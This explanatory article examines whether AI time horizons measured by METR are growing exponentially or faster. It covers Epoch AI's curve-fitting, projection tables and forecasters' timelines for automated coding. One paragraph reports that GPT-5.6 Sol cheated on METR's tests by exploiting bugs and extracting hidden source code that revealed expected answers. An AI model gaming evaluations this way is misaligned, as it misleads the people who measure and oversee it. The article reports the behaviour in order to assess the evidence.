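None of this amounts to a closed loop. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. However, judgement may be less of an obstacle than people have assumed. In preliminary results from the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions on tasks where the right choice can be checked.

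### Is METR's trend exponential?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation tests each model on software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve relating task length to the model's probability of success, and finds the length at which that probability is 50%.

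The time horizon has grown from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 17 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days when the trend is measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

These numbers could reflect either continuing acceleration or a single change in the growth rate. Epoch AI tested the two explanations in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: METR's time horizon, an index of general ability, an index of mathematics, and a machine-learning test called WeirdML. It then scored the curves on how well they predicted later results, mainly those of the following six months. This is the hindcasting method that Nagy and colleagues recommended for hardware.

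Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines fit these three best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Reasoning models, which developers began releasing in 2024, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used a logarithmic scale for the time horizon, so each straight line there is a steady exponential. Several curves that keep accelerating fit individual measures nearly as well, so the data can't rule them out.

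WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts per task and no outside tools, and developers have not trained their models for such conditions. The measures that did speed up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which developers were expanding at the time, because a computer can check the answers. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* therefore predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing and can't expand as quickly.

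The newest data do not decide the matter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 |
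| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 |

The horizon doubled about every two and a half months from the first model to the last, but the ranges for those two models overlap. METR's fit to all models since 2023 now gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. That is almost the same as in January, so the models released since then don't show the doubling time shrinking further.

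The test is nearing the limit of what it can measure. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. Of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, only five have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. Such an error distorts the recent part of the curve, which is the part that matters for detecting acceleration.

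Cheating makes the latest results even harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11 hours if METR counts the attempts in which it cheated as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The lowest estimate would put the model below Mythos Preview, while the highest would mean a very sharp acceleration. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

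### Must the trend bend upward eventually?

The AI Futures Project also has a theoretical argument for superexponential growth. If AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, the group reasons, its time horizon must then become infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. A reader with a background in physics replied that superexponential trends are "unphysical" and that an exponential is usually the right default.

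The argument is valid for this measure, but it is of little help in forecasting the next few years. The horizon could double steadily until it covers projects that take several decades and only then become infinite. An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI's failure rate stays within the chosen standard however long the task is, not that its ability is infinite.

The forecast depends on the success rate AI is measured against. METR requires 50% success at every task length, although people also fail more often on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead compares models with the success rates of METR's human testers. By that standard, AI would reach human level at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. The post found that superexponential growth was not yet well supported on METR's own measure. METR gives its human success rates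 little weight because it did not pay the testers in a way that encouraged them to finish long tasks.

### How much does the choice move the dates?

A simple projection shows why the dispute matters. The table starts from 17.4 hours in April 2026, and the first doubling takes 129 days. In one column the doubling time stays constant, and in the other each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

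| Time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | June 2027 | April 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | September 2028 | January 2028 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | July 2030 | October 2028 |
| Infinite | never | October 2029 |

The two projections differ by less than two months for month-long tasks, which is far too little to detect with current measurements. For career-long tasks, they differ by 21 months.

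The effect was much larger in the AI Futures Project's model, which used time horizons to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one setting, which determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, can move that date from 2028 to 2049. The model has 33 settings, while METR's alternative has eight and does not use time horizons in this way.

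The AI Futures Project has since accepted that this was a serious weakness, partly because it is unclear which horizon an automated coder would need. It now prefers to extrapolate the coding speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that the present speed-up was twofold and that an automated coder would require about 20-fold. He assumed that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. Rising from 1 to 19 would therefore take log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

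This calculation avoids the dispute over the time horizon but depends on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. The result is 13 months if the speed-up is fourfold, as Anthropic's employees reported, and 44 months if it is 1.04-fold, METR's lowest figure.

The group also tried a third method, based on the leading AI company's revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less so than if the forecasts were independent, because the same people chose the settings for each method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

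### What do forecasters expect now?

Forecasts have moved in both directions as the evidence and the models changed. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. The forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would delay the milestones.

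Early forecasts can change quickly. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at first expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In November, he said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, mainly because of how quickly it had advanced in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil remained more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published two weeks later.

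| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (early 2026) | automated coder | median of mid-2028 |
| Another author of the AI Futures model | automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| METR's simpler model | 99% of AI research automated | about 2032 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
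| Erdil | full automation | median of 2040 |

These dates refer to different milestones, so some of them are compatible. Coding could be automated in 2028 and the rest of the economy only in 2040 if the software loop stalls for lack of computing power. Further acceleration would then have to come from better chips and more factories, and each new round of either currently takes years.
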